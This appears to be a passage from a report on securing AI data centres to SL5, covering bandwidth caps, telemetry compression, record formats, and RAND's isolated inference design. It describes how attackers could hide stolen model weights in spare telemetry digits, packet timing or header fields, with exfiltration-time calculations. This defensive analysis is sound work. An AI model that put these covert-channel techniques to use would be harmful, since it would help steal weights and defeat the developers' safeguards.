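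Some secrets are so small that a bandwidth cap cannot protect them. The SL5 draft counts research and software among the assets that need protection, and 100 MB of source code would cross a 254 kbps link in under an hour. A 256-bit encryption key would cross in about a millisecond. Under the draft, transfers above the cap go on encrypted drives, so a thief who stole one would need only the key from inside the enclave to read it.

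### Fitting telemetry under the cap

The table shows how much several methods reduce Case T's flow of 100 readings a second from each accelerator. The rates are calculated from Case T's assumptions, and nobody has measured them on a real cluster.

| Method | Outbound rate | Reduction | What engineers outside lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 1,280 Mbps | None | Nothing |
| Keep monitoring inside the enclave | 0 | Complete | All direct access to the readings |
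| Take readings once a minute | 21 Mbps | 60 times | Events shorter than a minute |
| Report on 1% of accelerators | 12.8 Mbps | 100 times | Faults on the other 99% |
| Send the lowest, average and highest reading for each 1,000 accelerators | 3.8 Mbps | 333 times | Which accelerator is at fault |
| The same summaries once a minute | 64 kbps | 20,000 times | Short events and the location of faults |
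| The same summaries once a minute, at one byte per value | 4 kbps | 320,000 times | Fine differences between readings as well |
| Send only alerts, 10,000 a day at 100 bytes each | 0.09 kbps | 14 million times | Readings from before the fault, and faults that no rule covers |

The first approach the SL5 draft suggests for any system that handles a lot of data is to keep the monitoring inside. The monitoring has to run in the weight enclave itself, because if it ran in the wider isolated network, the raw telemetry would still have to cross the capped boundary. Staff could not avoid this by viewing the enclave's screens from elsewhere, because a remote display needs several megabits per second, which would exceed the cap by itself.

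On-site monitoring preserves all the data but requires more from staff and reduces flexibility. Under the draft, anyone who enters the protected rooms without an escort needs the highest of five levels of vetting, and no one may work there alone. An engineer who wanted a new diagnostic tool at night would have to wait for someone to approve and sign it, and a chip maker's specialists could not log in remotely to help. For problems that the approved tools and local staff can handle, diagnosis would be as good as in an ordinary data centre.

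Aggregated telemetry can show general trends in a cluster's health, such as rising temperature, but it is worse at locating faults. If one accelerator in a group of 1,000 overheats, the highest reading rises and the average hardly changes, but the summary does not identify the accelerator. Including the ID of the hottest accelerator would fix this and add only a few bytes. Slow accelerators are harder to find this way because a training run proceeds at the speed of its slowest part, so every accelerator in the group may look slow.

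Sampling alone is not a practical way to fit under the cap. To reduce Case T to 254 kbps, each accelerator would have to report only once every 84 minutes. A run at Beam's average pace completes about 1,260 training steps in that time, so a fault could ruin hours of work before it appeared in two readings. Uneven sampling is more useful, for example with frequent readings from a few machines that have recently failed and rare readings from the rest.

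Alerts normally take up the least bandwidth. But if a power or network failure made all 100,000 accelerators raise an alert at once, the 10 MB of messages would take more than five minutes to cross a 254 kbps link, and Reflection's on-call staff needed to see problems within a minute. The monitoring system would therefore have to merge alerts with a common cause before sending them. Alerts also need rules written in advance, and the failures that take longest to diagnose are often ones nobody expected.

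After an alert, engineers usually want the detailed readings from just before it. Ten minutes of full telemetry from 1,000 accelerators comes to 960 MB, which would take more than eight hours to send at 254 kbps. The same record from a 72-accelerator rack would take 36 minutes. A developer could keep the full record inside, send summaries routinely and release small extracts on request. This would work for a fault in a single rack but not for a fault that spreads across the cluster.

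### Formats that leave little room to hide data

A guard can check telemetry more easily than web pages or video, because every record can have the same layout. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends enforced formats alongside rate limits and quotas on outbound data. The developer could fix the order of the values and send one timestamp per record. The guard would then reject any record with the wrong length or a reading outside its plausible range.

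A valid record can still carry stolen data. Case T gives each reading an eight-byte value, though a temperature in whole degrees fits in one byte. An attacker could write weights into the spare digits while keeping the temperature within its permitted range. Rounding every reading to one byte before it reaches the guard removes most of that spare space. The attacker could then only falsify the readings themselves, and engineers might notice implausible temperatures.

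The one-byte summaries in the table come to 4 kbps. Even if an attacker replaced every value with stolen data, sending out 1 TB would take 63 years. The compressed 125 GB copy would take almost 8 years and the 12.5 GB copy about nine and a half months. If telemetry were the only outbound traffic, the developer could set the cap at 4 kbps and make stealing even the most compressed copy very slow. But after a fault, the ten-minute extract from one rack would take more than a day and a half to send.

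Attackers can also signal without changing the contents of a record, for example by varying when each packet leaves or hiding data in unused header fields. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway device that erases timing signals and data hidden in protocol headers before traffic leaves a cluster. The device is meant to let outside inspectors verify what a data centre has been computing, but it would also suit an outbound telemetry link. A telemetry system can remove most timing signals more simply by sending a record of the same size at the same moment every minute, whether or not anything has happened.

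### RAND's design for inference

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes purpose-built SL5 sites that run finished models and do not train them. These sites need much less outbound data than a training cluster. The design divides each facility into strictly separated parts connected by one-way diodes. Engineers would use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, on the protocols between the parts and on other critical components.

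RAND says such sites can be built today with proven technologies, but it also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping now. Its claim therefore concerns the components and doesn't mean that anyone has shown a whole facility working. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because their restrictions make them unsuitable for general use.

The restrictions apply to connectivity, software and physical access. A related presentation suggests how severe they might be. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer, who works at RAND, and Young (2026) applied a safety-engineering method to protecting an AI data centre from a hostile state. They chose a site that tolerates delays and works intermittently, with fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and as few people as possible. The ban on networking goes further than RAND's August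 design, which permits limited connections through diodes.

Limited connectivity is practical because inference needs only prompts to go in and answers to come out. If users can wait, a guard has time to inspect each prompt and answer. The weights enter once, and 1 TB takes about 27 minutes over a link delivering 5 Gbps. Because the software is fixed, the site needs no stream of code updates, and engineers have time to prove properties of the small system. Restricted access is tolerable because inference servers are largely independent, so operators can switch off a failed server and lose a little capacity, without sending out detailed telemetry to diagnose the failure.

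Even with these restrictions, a bandwidth cap is not sufficient for a busy site. One hundred servers writing at DeepSeek's speed would produce about 25 Mbps of answers at 17 bits per token, enough to move 1 TB out in less than four days. At that scale, protection has to come mainly from keeping the weights away from whatever sends the answers, which is presumably why the design relies heavily on partitions and verified protocols.

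### Why training research is harder

Training research conflicts with all three restrictions. Researchers change their code many times a day, but the proofs in RAND's design depend on the software staying the same. Researchers also bring in new datasets, sometimes petabytes of them, and adjust them after seeing how a model performs. A large training run connects thousands of accelerators, so a single fault can stop all of them, and engineers need detailed telemetry to find it quickly. A restriction that delays each answer from an inference site by a few minutes could take up most of a research team's working day.

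Anthropic's experience suggests that the change would be difficult. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a project to simulate, on a very small scale, how its main work would run on isolated networks with limited remote connections, and how much productivity it would lose. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test the effect on productivity, though it had not focused on the corresponding physical security. It has not published the results. It plans to move inference into isolated environments first, in the near future.

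The SL5 draft is mainly intended for a developer close to fully automating AI research, so an inference site protects only part of that developer's work. The site could still support the rest. To save bandwidth, the draft suggests, among other things, keeping the most capable model inside the enclave and having it send out high-level plans for experiments, which weaker models in the wider isolated network then carry out. A 2,000-token plan takes about an eighth of a second to cross a 254 kbps link. Developers could run experiments on less sensitive models this way with little outbound traffic, but they could not train the next protected model, because its weights, its changing code and the telemetry needed to keep the run going would all be inside the same enclave.
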